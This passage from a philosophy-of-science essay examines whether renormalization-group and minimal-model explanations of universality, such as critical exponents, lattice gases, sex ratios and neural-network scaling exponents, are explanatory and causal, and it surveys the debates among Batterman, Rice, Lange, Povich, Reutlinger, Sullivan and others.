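For stability, let $\lambda$ be the strength of the coupling between second neighbors divided by that between nearest neighbors. Kadanoff's claim in 1971 was that the magnetization for any such $\lambda$ has the form

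$$M_\lambda(t, h) = A\, M_0(Ct,\ Bh),$$

where $M_0$ is the magnetization with no second-neighbor coupling and the numbers $A$, $B$ and $C$ depend on $\lambda$. The curve keeps its shape and only the units change. The flow explains why, because changing $\lambda$ shifts the starting point within a single basin of attraction.

One of Kadanoff's examples of such a path, from the Ising model to the Heisenberg model, leads out of the basin. Heisenberg spins can point in any direction in three dimensions, and Batterman notes that this changes the phase transition problem. *Relating Theories via Renormalization* (Kadanoff, 2011) lists different critical fixed points for spins with one, two and three components. Symmetry matters because a term that breaks it can be relevant. Franklin describes a Heisenberg magnet whose spins align slightly more easily along one axis. It starts out with Heisenberg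 exponents, but this asymmetry grows under the flow, and the magnet crosses over to Ising exponents closer to the critical temperature.

To see why dimension matters, physicists usually replace the grid with a smooth field $\phi(x)$, the average of the order parameter in a small region around the point $x$. The region has to be much larger than the distance between atoms and much smaller than the correlation length. The standard Hamiltonian for this field bears the names of Landau, Ginzburg and Wilson:

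$$H = \int d^dx \left[\tfrac{1}{2}\zeta^2 |\nabla\phi|^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}\theta\,\phi^2 + \tfrac{1}{4!}\eta\,\phi^4\right].$$

The first term makes rapid changes from place to place cost energy, $\theta$ plays the part of the temperature, and $\eta$ keeps $\phi$ from growing without limit. Coarse-graining now means averaging over the ripples in $\phi$ with the shortest wavelengths. Franklin gives a test for what happens to a term proportional to $\phi^p$ near the fixed point at which $\eta$ is zero:

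$$y_p = p - \frac{d(p-2)}{2}.$$

The coefficient of the $\phi^4$ term has scaling dimension $4 - d$. Above four dimensions, the term is irrelevant and the mean-field exponents are correct. Below four dimensions, it grows and drives the system to a different fixed point with different exponents. In three dimensions, $\phi^6$ is marginal by this test (further calculation shows that it is irrelevant), and all higher even powers are irrelevant.

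Wilson and Fisher calculated the new exponents by treating $\epsilon = 4 - d$ as a small number. For the exponent $\gamma$, which describes how strongly a magnet responds to a weak field, they found $1 + \epsilon/6$ for Ising symmetry, plus smaller corrections. Without those corrections, the formula gives 1.17 in three dimensions, compared with 1 in mean-field theory and 1.25 in the simulations that Mainwood tabulates. More general formulas depend only on the dimension $d$ and the number $n$ of components of the order parameter. They assume that the forces between spins have a short range. Duminil-Copin adds that if the couplings fall off slowly enough with distance, the rate of decay also affects the universality class.

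### Do block spins explain universality?

Franklin and Batterman disagree about which version of the renormalization group (RG) explains universality. The real-space version works on a grid and averages over blocks of spins, while the field-theoretic version works on the field $\phi$. Following Mainwood, Franklin argues that only the field-theoretic version explains universality.

Mainwood objects to the approximations. Real-space calculations generate an endless series of new couplings, which has to be cut off somewhere. Physicists tailor the cutoff and the rest of the procedure to each model. He quotes Kadanoff's quip that anyone who knows the answer can invent a transformation that leads to it. Franklin thinks a more basic problem would remain even if the approximations were perfect. The real-space calculation treats one representative model for each class. It can show that second-neighbor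 couplings don't affect the exponents of an Ising magnet, but that doesn't show that carbon dioxide, which is not an Ising magnet, has the same exponents. A physicist who simply applies the result to carbon dioxide is assuming the universality that the argument was supposed to establish.

One way to bring in fluids is the lattice gas, a grid on which each site is either empty or occupied by a molecule. Labeling occupied sites $+1$ and empty ones $-1$ turns its Hamiltonian exactly into that of an Ising model in a magnetic field. Franklin replies that the lattice gas only crudely approximates a real fluid, whose molecules can move in many more ways, and that physicists justify the approximation by appealing to universality. Besides, the relabeling connects the lattice gas to the Ising model without using the RG.

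Batterman directs the charge of circularity at the field-theoretic calculation instead. That calculation starts from a Hamiltonian that already leaves out the atoms. The Hamiltonian is an integral over a fixed number of dimensions, and it contains only even powers of $\phi$ because physicists have already assumed that the order parameter is symmetric. In Batterman's view, a Hamiltonian designed for systems with a certain dimension and symmetry can't explain why those features matter and others don't. Using it has to be justified from the atomic scale, which he thinks real-space methods can do. He also calls it a myth that there are two kinds of RG explanation.

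He is right that the field-theoretic version needs this justification, but he underrates what it achieves. Landau's theory uses the same powers of the order parameter and gives $\beta = 1/2$ in every dimension. If the form of the Hamiltonian already contained the answer, the RG would also give $\beta = 1/2$. Instead, it gives exponents that depend on $d$ and $n$, and it shows that many further terms make no difference. This explains much of why dimension and symmetry matter.

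Franklin's objection to the real-space version is also sound, but it applies to the calculations physicists have carried out so far, not to block averaging as such. He says he is not ruling out a real-space explanation in principle. The two versions are closely related mathematically. Fisher writes both as cases of one general transformation, and Jona-Lasinio explains that different transformations give the same exponents if a smooth change of variables connects them. Fisher also suggests how the two versions might fit together. After enough coarse-graining, he proposes, a microscopic Hamiltonian should take on a more or less generic form, which would explain why the Landau–Ginzburg–Wilson form is a good place to start.

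For most real substances nobody has carried out that derivation, as Franklin admits, or written down the irrelevant terms that set one substance apart from another. Franklin's best evidence that such terms could represent real differences is crossover, where theorists have successfully matched terms to physical details, but those terms are relevant or marginal ones. (In a later paper, Franklin (2019), in *Universality Reduced*, argues that lower-level physics can explain why critical systems look the same at every scale, which is the main assumption behind the RG account.)

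Flipping every spin in an Ising model leaves its energy unchanged if there is no outside field, which is why odd powers of $\phi$ drop out. No real fluid has an equivalent symmetry between liquid and vapor. Guggenheim's data show this asymmetry, because the average of the liquid and vapor densities rises as a fluid cools, when perfect symmetry would keep it constant. To put carbon dioxide in the Ising class, physicists therefore have to show that the asymmetry is itself irrelevant. Calculations at the Ising fixed point indicate that it is, once a redefinition of the variables has absorbed part of it. But those calculations start from the field $\phi$, not from molecules of carbon dioxide, so the measured exponents remain an important part of the case for including carbon dioxide in the class.

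## Minimal models and the dispute over common features

Physicists use the Ising model to calculate critical exponents for fluids, although no fluid contains a grid of spins. Rodriguez (2021), in *Idealizations and Analogies*, recounts that physicists devised the model in the 1920s to explain how iron becomes magnetic, but that it contradicts what they later learned about the quantum origin of magnetism. Its exponents still fit real fluids and magnets, as well as alloys in which two kinds of atom settle into an alternating pattern.

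Philosophers disagree about how such an unrealistic model can explain anything about real materials. Some say it explains because it accurately represents a few features it shares with them, such as the number of dimensions. Others say the explanation comes from showing that the remaining features make no difference.

### Batterman and Rice's proposal

Goldenfeld, a physicist, recommends starting with a minimal model, the one that "most economically caricatures the essential physics." In *Minimal Model Explanations*, Batterman and Rice (2014) ask why such caricatures explain anything. They argue against what they call common-features accounts, which say that a model explains a behavior by accurately representing the features responsible for it. Some of these accounts require the model to get the causes or the mechanism right, while others require only a matching mathematical structure.

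Batterman and Rice object that all these accounts run together how accurate a model has to be and what makes it explanatory. On a common-features account, a model that is accurate in the right respects explains for that very reason. Batterman and Rice accept that a minimal model usually shares some features with the systems it represents, but they deny that this is why it explains. In their view, it explains because there is a "story about why large classes of features are irrelevant" to the behavior. The story has to answer three questions:

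- **Necessity:** Why are the shared features necessary for the behavior?
- **Irrelevance:** Why do the other details, which the model omits or distorts, make no difference?
- **Prevalence:** Why do such different systems have these features in common?

Batterman and Rice propose to answer these questions with the RG or a similar method. If the method takes the minimal model and the real systems to the same fixed point, a physicist can use the model in place of the real systems. They say that the analysis also identifies, as a by-product, the features shared by the whole class.

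### A fluid on a grid

Their main example is the flow of liquids and gases. Engineers use the Navier–Stokes equations, which have no terms for molecules, for water, air and oil, changing only a few constants such as density and viscosity.

The lattice gas automaton produces the same kind of flow from simple rules. Its particles move on a grid where each point has six neighbors, and each particle travels in one of the six directions. At each time step, every particle moves to the next point in its direction. When particles meet and their momenta add up to zero, as in a head-on collision between two of them, their directions turn by 60 degrees, which keeps the total momentum at zero.

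A smooth flow appears with thousands of particles and some averaging over patches of the grid. In 1989 Kadanoff, McNamara and Zanetti showed that the model reproduces the parabolic profile of slow, steady flow through a pipe. The fluid moves fastest in the middle and is still at the walls. Halfway from the middle to a wall, it moves at three-quarters of its top speed.

Batterman and Rice list three features that the lattice gas shares with real fluids. Particles affect only their neighbors (locality), collisions preserve the number of particles and their total momentum (conservation), and the fluid has no preferred direction (symmetry). The grid does have preferred directions, but six are enough to make the large-scale flow behave the same whichever way it points. A similar gas on a square grid, which has only four, also conserves particles and momentum, but its flow depends on its direction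 relative to the grid.

Explaining the flow of a lattice gas by the irrelevance of microscopic detail works fairly well. Batterman and Rice use Kadanoff's blocks of spins, a method for magnets, to illustrate how detail is discarded. For the lattice gas, the corresponding step is to average over patches much larger than the grid spacing. Changing the collision rules while keeping the three shared features then changes the viscosity, but the flow still obeys equations of the same form. On a square grid, which lacks one of the features, the flow does not obey equations of that form.

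### One son for every daughter

The other example comes from biology. Many species produce about as many males as females, although they differ greatly in how they mate and raise their young. The biologist Ronald Fisher gave an explanation in 1930. If males are scarce, a newborn male has better mating prospects than a newborn female, so parents with an inherited tendency to have sons will have more grandchildren than average. The tendency spreads until males are no longer scarce. The same reasoning applies if females are scarce.

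A short calculation shows where this process stops. Every animal in the next generation has one father and one mother, so all the sons together produce the same number of grandchildren, $G$, as all the daughters together. Let there be $N_M$ sons and $N_F$ daughters, and let each cost its parents $C_M$ or $C_F$ in food and effort. Each unit of effort then yields $G/(N_M C_M)$ grandchildren if parents spend it on sons and $G/(N_F C_F)$ if they spend it on daughters. Neither choice is better when $N_M C_M = N_F C_F$, and therefore

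$$\frac{N_M}{N_M + N_F} = \frac{C_F}{C_M + C_F}.$$

If sons and daughters cost the same, half the offspring are male. If a son costs twice as much as a daughter, a third are. (Povich (2016), in *Minimal Models and the Generalized Ontic Conception of Scientific Explanation*, repeats a version of the formula from Batterman and Rice with $C_M$ on top, which gives the fraction of daughters.)

Batterman and Rice say that the feature these populations share is a linear substitution cost, which Povich takes to mean that sons and daughters cost the same on average. But a linear cost means only that parents can always exchange sons for daughters at a constant rate. Parents will produce equal numbers of each only if that rate is one for one.

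Ronald Fisher's argument does show that some details are irrelevant, including how unevenly males reproduce. In a herd where one male in ten fathers all the calves, most sons leave no offspring, but the average son still leaves as many as the average daughter when the sexes are equal in number. The starting sex ratio is also irrelevant, because selection corrects an excess of either sex.

But the argument doesn't cover the other ways populations can differ. It contains no transformation that acts on descriptions of populations, and nothing like the scaling dimensions that separate relevant couplings from irrelevant ones in a magnet. Povich points out that biologists would need some method other than the RG, and that Batterman and Rice don't say what it might be. Without one, it is hard to know which other details would change the ratio. Some do, such as competition between brothers for mates,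 which occurs in some wasps. W. D. Hamilton showed in 1967 that mothers then do better by having mostly daughters.

Rodriguez also notes a related shift in the meaning of "universality". In the 1970s it became a technical term in physics for matching critical exponents, and physicists later extended it to other phenomena that similarly lacked a characteristic scale and could be described with the same mathematics. The sex ratio meets neither condition. It may still be a good example of a simple model explaining a widespread pattern, but it gives little support to the claim that a universality class explains the pattern.

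### Lange's objections

Lange (2015) first argues in *On "Minimal Model Explanations"* that belonging to the same universality class is a symmetric relation, so if it lets the lattice gas explain how water flows, it should also let water explain how the lattice gas flows. Yet scientists don't explain the behavior of a simple model by citing the behavior of a messy real system.

McKenna (2021), in *Marc Lange on Minimal Model Explanations*, replies that Lange has mistaken what Batterman and Rice want to explain. They want to know why many different fluids, and some very crude models, all flow in the same way. Their explanation does not treat water's behavior as the explanandum or the lattice gas as the explanans, so neither has to explain the other.

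This answers Lange, but it makes the minimal model much less important. If the demonstration of irrelevance explains why the whole class behaves alike, the lattice gas is just another member of the class, though one that is easy to calculate with. That is a good reason to study it, but Batterman and Rice set out to account for the explanatory power of the models themselves.

Lange also argues that Batterman and Rice's proposal turns into the common-features account they reject, because all the members of a universality class share the feature of flowing to the same fixed point. McKenna accepts that this is a common feature in a literal sense. But on a common-features account, a model explains by representing its target accurately, and the lattice gas doesn't represent water's flow to that fixed point. Sharing a fixed point also doesn't determine how accurate the model has to be.

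McKenna is right about the definition, but the disagreement at this point is mostly about labels. Saying that two systems flow to the same fixed point explains very little until someone shows why they do, which for fluids involves locality, conservation and symmetry. Lange can call these common features, and Batterman and Rice can reply that nobody would know they were the important ones without the rest of the demonstration.

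Lange's case is strongest on the prevalence question. If a physicist explains some aspect of a fluid's flow by the fluid's symmetry, someone may wonder why the fluid is symmetric, but Lange says that leaving this unanswered doesn't make the explanation incomplete. McKenna replies that we need answers to all three questions before we can use a minimal model to explain anything. Otherwise we can't tell whether the model resembles real fluids by coincidence, or how far to rely on it.

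That is a good reason to answer the irrelevance question, but not the prevalence question. An engineer who wants to use the lattice gas for water only needs to know that water has no preferred direction, and experiments can establish this without explaining it.

### Do dimension and symmetry explain the exponents?

Alexander Reutlinger defends the common features account using critical phenomena, Batterman's strongest example. In Reutlinger's view, fluids and magnets have the same critical exponents because they have the same number of dimensions and the same symmetry. The theory of gases contains an explanation of the same form. Helium and nitrogen have very different molecules, but both approximately obey the ideal gas law, and the average kinetic energy of the molecules plays the same part in explaining why.

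Batterman answers that naming dimension and symmetry doesn't explain why the exponents depend on them. The two sides disagree about a remark by Michael Fisher, who compared a good model to a political cartoon that captures a face in a few strokes by emphasizing the most important features. Lange reads this as support for a common-features account. Batterman accepts the reading but says it doesn't explain why those features are the important ones.

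Why shared features affect systems' behavior is a better question than why different systems share them. Batterman and Rice had asked the second question, and Povich and Lange could fairly reply that it may have no interesting answer. For example, carbon dioxide and a block of iron are both three-dimensional because physical space is. But why the number of dimensions should affect an exponent is a puzzle, and the renormalization group solves much of it.

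For Reutlinger, shared features such as dimension and symmetry are only part of an explanation that also includes the RG calculation. Similarly, average kinetic energy explains the gas law only together with the laws of mechanics and some statistics. Both sides therefore accept the RG calculation as part of the explanation, but they disagree about how much the shared features contribute to it.

Rodriguez gives a way to divide the dispute into a question about a single system and a question about its class. To explain the exponent of carbon dioxide, a physicist can argue that carbon dioxide is three-dimensional and has a one-component order parameter, that every critical system of this kind has $\beta \approx 0.33$, and that carbon dioxide therefore does too. The common features place carbon dioxide in its class. But the general premise is just the claim that the class exists, so the physicist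 needs the RG to explain why it exists. Reutlinger's account fits the single-system question well, while Batterman's complaint is justified when someone offers the same short argument as an answer to the class question.

Models also differ in what they share with their targets. Rodriguez compares the Ising model with two others that explain a wide range of systems. The ideal gas resembles real gases physically, because both consist of small particles in motion. The harmonic oscillator, the standard model of regular vibration, may share only an equation with its targets. A pendulum and an electrical circuit can both fit it without having similar parts. Rodriguez argues that explanations of critical phenomena combine physical and formal resemblance in a special way, which makes them largely independent of the microscopic description.

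### Apples, tomatoes and bowling balls

Povich argues that the RG alone can't answer the three questions, and that a model can explain without answers to them.

According to Povich, the RG shows that details are irrelevant without showing why. He compares this with the cerebellum, which contains more neurons than the cerebral cortex but seems to play no part in consciousness. Someone can know that it plays no part without knowing why. If the RG shows only that the same behavior results whatever the details, then saying that this is why the details are irrelevant adds no information.

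The comparison is unfair because an RG derivation shows more than physicists would learn from running many simulations and finding that the details never mattered. For sums of random numbers, it shows that lopsidedness fades because rescaling shrinks it faster than addition builds it up, and it also shows where this reasoning stops working. Povich himself admits that, for the lattice gas, the line between showing *that* the details don't matter and showing *why* they don't is blurry.

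His argument about the prevalence question is stronger. Many liquid crystals have rod-shaped molecules that tend to line up, so they lack the symmetry of water, and the ordinary Navier–Stokes equations don't describe them accurately. The RG can show that symmetry matters, but not which liquids have it. To find out why water is symmetric and these liquid crystals aren't, we have to study their molecules.

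Povich argues that the questions are unnecessary, using the example of apples, tomatoes and bowling balls, which all roll down a slope because they are approximately spherical. A model of a plain sphere would explain this by representing the one feature that matters. It wouldn't need to explain why color is irrelevant or why apples and bowling balls are both round. Povich also sees a threat of regress, because if an explanation failed whenever it cited something that itself needed explaining, almost every explanation would fail.

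The rolling example seems to need no irrelevance story partly because we already know the story. For a ball of mass $m$ and radius $R$ that rolls without slipping down a slope of angle $\theta$, mechanics gives the acceleration

$$a = \frac{g \sin\theta}{1 + I/(mR^2)},$$

where $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity and $I$ is the moment of inertia, which measures how far the ball's mass lies from its axis. For a uniform solid ball, $I = \tfrac{2}{5}mR^2$, so the mass and radius cancel and the acceleration is $\tfrac{5}{7}g\sin\theta$ for a marble and a bowling ball alike. A thin hollow ball has $I = \tfrac{2}{3}mR^2$ and accelerates at only $\tfrac{3}{5}g\sin\theta$. If we only want to know why round things roll, their shape is enough. If we want to know why they keep pace with each other, we need the calculation, which shows that size and weight don't matter and that hollowness does. Someone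 who had only compared solid balls might never have thought of hollowness.

Povich's own account is a broader version of the common-features view. On his account, a model explains a behavior when it represents what the behavior depends on, causally or not, so that we can work out how changes in those things would change the behavior. The RG is then a method for discovering which features to represent. He finds support in an older paper where Batterman imagines that physics has found the only two parameters that matter for pain in humans, reptiles and Martians. Batterman wrote that we would then have our explanation of how such different creatures can all feel pain, which looks to Povich like an explanation by common features.

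Povich's account requires a model to represent all and only the relevant features. Knowing that a model meets this condition requires showing that everything it leaves out is irrelevant, which is most of what Batterman and Rice asked for. Povich rejects the further claim that we must explain why the relevant features are so widespread, and that objection succeeds.

### Rice's broader use of universality classes

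Rice went on to use universality classes for a different purpose, to justify using models with false assumptions. Rice (2018), in *Idealized Models, Holistic Distortions, and Universality*, opposes the approach, common among philosophers, of defending these assumptions one at a time by showing that each distorts only something irrelevant. Rice (2020), in *Universality and Modeling Limiting Behaviors*, points out that many successful models distort things that do make a difference. A scientist can still be justified in using such a model if it belongs to the same universality class as the real system, even if nobody has explained why the class exists. Rice adds that there are other ways to justify a model, and that shared membership isn't a complete explanation.

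One of Rice's examples is the Eden model of growth. It starts with a single occupied site on a grid. At each step, a randomly chosen empty site next to an occupied one becomes occupied. The cells are identical, never die and never move. Scientists have nevertheless used models of this kind for epidemics, forest fires and the growth of towns.

The Eden model belongs to a universality class that bears the names of Kardar, Parisi and Zhang (KPZ). They described the height $h$ of a growing edge with the equation

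$$\frac{\partial h}{\partial t} = \nu \nabla^2 h + \frac{\lambda}{2} (\nabla h)^2 + F + \eta.$$

The first term on the right fills in valleys, the second makes the growth rate depend on the local slope, $F$ is a steady advance, and $\eta$ is random noise. For the edge of a flat colony, the roughness at first grows as the 1/3 power of time, then levels off at a value proportional to the square root of the edge's length. The time it takes to level off grows as the 3/2 power of the length. An edge four times as long therefore ends up twice as rough and takes eight times as long to level off.

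In 2011 Bonachela and three colleagues compared these exponents with measurements of bacterial colonies. Different strains gave similar values, and some colonies seemed to belong to the KPZ class, but one exponent didn't reliably match. The team then tried a model with quenched noise, which varies from place to place but stays fixed over time. This model put the colonies in a different class that could account for all the observed exponents. They also found that their idealized cells reproduced the behavior of real colonies even though the model left out irregular shapes, long-range movement and chemicals outside the cells.

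Rice's approach is closer to what scientists can usually do, since they often have measurements long before they have a theory. But it relies on a looser idea of a universality class. *Modeling Multiscale Patterns*, also by Rice, defines a class as a set of systems that will behave similarly despite their physical differences. If membership means only that, saying that a model and a colony belong to the same class just repeats that they behave alike. Matching exponents can also be misleading, as in the case of superfluid helium.

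The bacterial study avoids part of this problem because it measured several exponents and gave up its first model when one of them didn't fit. But the second model was chosen partly because it did fit, so a fair test of it would use a quantity that played no part in the choice.

### A toy network and a transformer

A simple invented case shows how the two sides would apply to neural networks. Suppose that a theorist can solve a toy network exactly. Its data contain a long list of patterns, and the $k$-th pattern adds an amount proportional to $k^{-(1+s)}$ to the loss until the network learns it. The network learns the most important patterns first, and a network with $N$ weights learns $N$ of them. The loss that remains is then proportional to

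$$\sum_{k > N} k^{-(1+s)} \approx \int_N^\infty k^{-(1+s)}\, dk = \frac{N^{-s}}{s},$$

so the scaling exponent $\alpha$ equals $s$. Now suppose that the data have $s = 0.3$, and that a large transformer trained on them also has $\alpha = 0.3$. Does the toy network explain the transformer's exponent?

A supporter of common features would say that it does if the transformer's exponent depends on the same things. Besides sharing the data, the transformer must learn the patterns in roughly the same order, and the number it learns must grow in proportion to its size $N$. If the number grew only as the square root of $N$, the same data and order of learning would give $\alpha = 0.15$. Researchers could test the dependence by training both networks on new data with $s = 0.6$, which would double the toy's exponent. If the transformer's stayed at 0.3, the original match would have been a coincidence,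 or at least would not have resulted from the feature that fixes the toy's exponent.

Batterman and Rice would instead ask for a reason to think that the differences between the two networks don't affect $\alpha$. The theorist could try to turn the toy network into the transformer step by step, adding nonlinear operations, then more layers, then attention, the mechanism that connects the parts of a transformer's input. At each step, the theorist would have to show that the addition affects $\alpha$ less and less as the networks grow. If adding attention changed $\alpha$, this sequence would fail to show that the networks belong to the same class, even if $\alpha$ happened to return to 0.3 at the end. A different sequence might still show that they do.

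| Claim about the toy network | What we would have to know | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| It explains the transformer's exponent through shared features | Both exponents depend on $s$ in the same way, and the transformer learns patterns as the toy does | The transformer's exponent stays the same when $s$ changes |
| It explains because both networks lie in one universality class | The differences between them stop affecting $\alpha$ as the networks grow | One of the differences continues to change $\alpha$ in very large networks |
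| It is a justified stand-in for the transformer, in Rice's sense | The networks agree on several exponents, including some that played no part in choosing the toy | One exponent reliably fails to match |

The claim about shared features could be true even if nobody had established a universality class. Researchers might learn exactly how the transformer's exponent depends on its data, and find the same dependence in the toy model. But an engineer who wants to replace attention with an untried mechanism would still not know whether the new network will learn the same number of patterns in the same order, or whether $\alpha$ would stay the same even if it didn't.

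## Whether universality explanations are causal

If changing a network's training data also changes its scaling exponent, it is natural to say that the data caused the change. When a theorist explains an exponent by proving that a whole family of networks must share it, it is less clear what kind of explanation this is. Philosophers have argued about the same question for fluids and magnets since 2000, when Batterman claimed that the RG explanation of their critical exponents is not causal. Some philosophers accept his conclusion but reject his reason for it.

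### Causes, mechanisms and difference-makers

On Woodward's account, C causes E if some possible intervention on C would change E, where an intervention is a manipulation that can affect E only through C. A randomized drug trial comes close to such an intervention, because random assignment keeps the patients' other circumstances from determining who takes the drug. To explain E causally, we need the actual value of C and a rule that gives E for that value and for others. The rule doesn't have to hold for every value of C. Hooke's law explains how hard a spring pulls back, even though it fails for large stretches.

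A mechanistic explanation must also describe the parts of a system, how they are arranged, and how they act on one another to produce the outcome. An explanation can therefore be causal without being mechanistic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* gives the example of a trial that establishes that a drug causes recovery but not how the drug works.

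Michael Strevens starts from physics instead. He takes a full account of the physical influences that led to an event, such as a rock breaking a window, and removes or weakens every statement that isn't needed to derive that the window broke. The rock's exact weight can be dropped, because a slightly lighter rock would also have broken the window. The factors that remain are the difference-makers. He also requires cohesion, meaning that the possibilities covered by a weakened statement must be neighbors in terms of the underlying physics, so one explanation can't cover both rocks and sonic booms.

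Universality challenges this requirement. The renormalization group discards details that make no difference, much as Strevens recommends, but it gives a single explanation for the critical behavior of iron and carbon dioxide, which are not obviously similar at the atomic level. It is also unclear whether Strevens's procedure, which starts with causal information, could produce a noncausal explanation.

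Lange gives the simplest example of a non-causal explanation. A parent can't share 23 strawberries equally among three children without cutting any, because 23 isn't divisible by three. The bridges of Königsberg are a harder case. Euler proved that nobody could walk through the city crossing each of its seven bridges exactly once. We could intervene on the layout to make such a walk possible, by removing any one bridge, but the link between the layout and whether the walk is possible is purely mathematical.

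Woodward has proposed treating an explanation as non-causal if the link is mathematical in this way, or if nobody could intervene on the feature it cites. Planets can have stable orbits in three dimensions but not in four, and dimension fails Woodward's test here because nobody can change the dimension of space. Dimension passes the test in a magnet, because an experimenter can replace a thick block with a very thin film and get different critical exponents.

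### Two arguments that the RG explanation is not causal

In 2014 Reutlinger, in *Why Is There Universal Macro-Behavior?*, examined Batterman's original argument, which goes roughly as follows:

1. A causal explanation describes in detail the mechanism that produced the outcome.
2. An RG explanation works by leaving most of that detail out.
3. So an RG explanation is not causal.

Reutlinger rejects premise 1. An economist can explain causally why the price of a commodity rose while ignoring the psychology and biology of its buyers. Woodward and Strevens both allow causal explanations to leave out irrelevant detail. Batterman could insist that these explanations aren't causal either, but then the disagreement would be mainly about what the word "causal" means.

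Reutlinger nevertheless accepts Batterman's conclusion, and offers a different argument for it:

1. An explanation is non-causal if it contains a non-causal element that ensures its success.
2. Causal relations hold between events, and they run in one direction, from earlier to later.
3. Coarse-graining relates one Hamiltonian to another. Hamiltonians are not events, neither of them comes before the other in time, and both describe the same fluid.
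4. Coarse-graining and the flow to a fixed point ensure the success of the RG explanation.
5. So the RG explanation is non-causal.

Hamiltonians do carry causal information, since they describe how particles interact. Reutlinger treats this as background to the question, like the father's wish to share out his strawberries. We take the two fluids' Hamiltonians as given and ask why the fluids have the same exponents, and mathematics provides the answer. The strawberry case differs in that 23 could never have been divisible by three, whereas an RG transformation applies to a fluid only under certain physical conditions. Reutlinger thinks this difference doesn't matter as long as the mathematics isn't used to represent causes.

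He also raises what he calls the inter-systems challenge. Strevens can tell an ecologist which details to ignore when explaining the growth of a particular population of foxes and rabbits, but that question concerns a single system. Strevens's account can less obviously answer the class question.

### Sullivan's reply

In 2019 the philosopher Emily Sullivan argued that none of these considerations rules out a causal reading of RG explanations, though she doesn't claim to have proved that they are causal.

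Sullivan finds Reutlinger's first premise too broad. We might explain why all ravens are black by describing how certain genes produce the color, but we would have to add that all ravens have those genes. This addition is essential and isn't a causal claim, yet most people would call the whole explanation causal. She suggests that an explanation is non-causal only if its non-causal element is the main reason it works and has lost its connection to the causes of the phenomenon.

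Her main objection is that abstraction is not an event. A physicist replaces a list of molecules with the pressure of a gas on paper, but the pressure can still break glass. Similarly, a coarse-grained Hamiltonian still represents interactions in the fluid, only over longer distances.

Sullivan gives an example of different systems that behave alike. A helium balloon in an airplane drifts toward the front of the cabin during takeoff, because the acceleration creates a difference in air pressure between the front and the back that pushes the balloon forward. A hydrogen balloon does the same. We can explain both by saying that each gas is lighter than air, and this explanation is still causal even though it leaves out everything specific to helium or hydrogen.

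She is right about abstraction, and the balloons show that a causal explanation can cover several kinds of system. But anyone who knows some physics can immediately see what the balloons have in common and why their other features don't matter. For fluids and magnets, we need the RG calculation to establish this, and Reutlinger claims that the calculation provides the explanation.

I see no reason to expect a single verdict on whether "the" RG explanation is causal, because the same RG calculation helps to explain different things. If a magnet's exponents change when an experimenter makes it thinner, they change because its effective dimension has changed, and that explanation is causal by Woodward's test. The calculation also helps to explain why so many different Hamiltonians lead to the same exponents. That explanation is a mathematical result about what follows from those Hamiltonians,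 and nothing anyone does to a magnet would change it.

### Reducing the explanation without replacing it

Franklin asks instead whether the RG explanation reduces to facts about atoms and molecules. On his account, it does if lower-level facts explain every dependence it relies on and justify everything it leaves out. The RG relies on critical systems looking the same at every scale, so he tries to explain this similarity using lower-level facts.

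Turning a liquid into vapor normally takes energy, called latent heat. At the critical point the latent heat falls to zero, and the fluid becomes so compressible that a tiny change in pressure changes its volume enormously. Bubbles can then grow freely, so they appear in all sizes. In some fluids they scatter so much light that the clear liquid turns milky. Fluctuations this large involve huge numbers of molecules, and the details of how individual molecules interact no longer matter. In a magnet, patches of aligned spins play the same role as the bubbles. Franklin allows the process that makes details irrelevant to differ between systems, as long as the details end up irrelevant.

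Franklin admits that this argument is qualitative and that nobody has worked out a full derivation. Still, it makes the success of the RG less mysterious, and it predicts that the explanation should stop working away from the critical point, where the bubbles die down and substances begin to behave differently from one another. Even so, he would keep the RG explanation, because it is simpler and more robust than a molecular account and applies to more systems.

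Reutlinger and Sullivan could both accept all of this. Bubbles grow over time and have causes, so the lower-level account is causal by anyone's standard. But that account explains why the mathematics applies to a fluid, so Reutlinger could still say that the mathematics explains why the fluid's exponents match a magnet's.

### Irrelevance as an experimental claim

Small-scale details are conditionally irrelevant, in Woodward's sense, if they stop mattering once the large-scale variables are fixed. Woodward defines this by interventions, so a claim that a detail doesn't matter is a claim about what experiments would show. In *Batter(man)ing Fundamentalism*, he asks whether conditional irrelevance captures part of what the RG does. He adds that his definition gives no method for finding the right large-scale variables, whereas the RG provides one for certain problems. Conditional irrelevance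 doesn't have to involve causes, though. *Autonomy generalised* extends it to cases where laws or the way a system evolves connect the large-scale facts.

Woodward also separates two kinds of universality. In the first, a single system passes through the states that make no difference, as when the molecules of a gas constantly change speed while the gas law continues to hold. The second covers different systems, such as a gas and a magnet. No physical process turns one into the other, and the path between them exists only in mathematics. Irrelevance is much easier to interpret causally when somebody can make the change. With neural networks, an experimenter can make it by editing one line of code and training again.

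Jhun, Palacios and Weatherall (2017), in *Market Crashes as Critical Phenomena?*, argue that a minimal model can give a causal explanation in Woodward's sense. Their example is a model of stock market crashes that Johansen, Ledoit and Sornette published in 2000. Traders in the model tend to copy their neighbors, much as spins in an Ising model tend to align. Close to a critical time $t_c$, copying can spread through the whole market, and the chance of a crash on any given day rises as

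$$h(t) \approx B\,(t_c - t)^{-a}.$$

If $a = 1/2$, a crash is ten times as likely on the day before $t_c$ as it was a hundred days before.

The model ignores nearly everything about real traders, but it implies that crashes would become less likely if regulators could make traders copy one another less. On Woodward's account, identifying such an intervention is enough for a causal explanation, provided that real markets would respond in the same way. The case of Jhun and colleagues counts against Batterman's original argument, because the model leaves out a great deal and still identifies causes. It has less force against Reutlinger, because the model explains why crashes happen, not why different markets crash in the same way.

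### Canonical models of neurons

The closest precedent for artificial networks comes from neuroscience. In 2014 the philosopher Mazviita Chirimuuta discussed canonical neural computations, operations that seem to recur in many parts of the brain and in different species. One of them is divisive normalization, in which a neuron's response depends on its own input $D_i$ divided by the total input to a group of neurons:

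$$R_i = \frac{D_i}{\sigma + \sum_j D_j}.$$

When the inputs are much larger than the constant $\sigma$, doubling all of them hardly changes the responses, so the neurons respond more to relative differences, such as those in brightness, than to absolute ones. Different circuits can carry out the division. Chirimuuta argued that the model explains by showing why the computation is useful, not by describing any of these circuits. On this account, the computation helps neurons with a limited range of firing rates encode information efficiently.

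Ross's example, from 2015, is closer to the RG. When the current into a neuron slowly rises past a threshold, some neurons start firing at a very low rate and then speed up smoothly. Physiologists call these Class I neurons, and they can have quite different ion channels, the pores that let charge cross the cell membrane. Mathematicians have shown that many detailed models of such neurons reduce, near the threshold, to a single equation,

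$$\frac{d\theta}{dt} = 1 - \cos\theta + (1 + \cos\theta)\,I,$$

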